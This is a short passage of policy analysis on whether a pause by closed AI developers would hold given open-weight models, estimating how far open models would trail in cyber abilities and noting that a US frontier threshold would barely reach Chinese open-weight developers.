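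Open models are harder to include in a pause. If all closed developers paused for six weeks while open developers continued, open models would trail by about 2.5 to 5.5 months in cyber abilities, instead of 4 to 7. The pause would delay the next dangerous capability but also shorten the adaptation buffer. Open developers might slow down too, since some of them train on the output of closed models, but how much is unclear.

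Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier and let a regulator set the threshold. That threshold would determine whether the rules cover developers of open models. Wherever it is set, an American law would have little power over the Chinese companies that made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and once they have published a model's weights, Americans can download them from almost anywhere.
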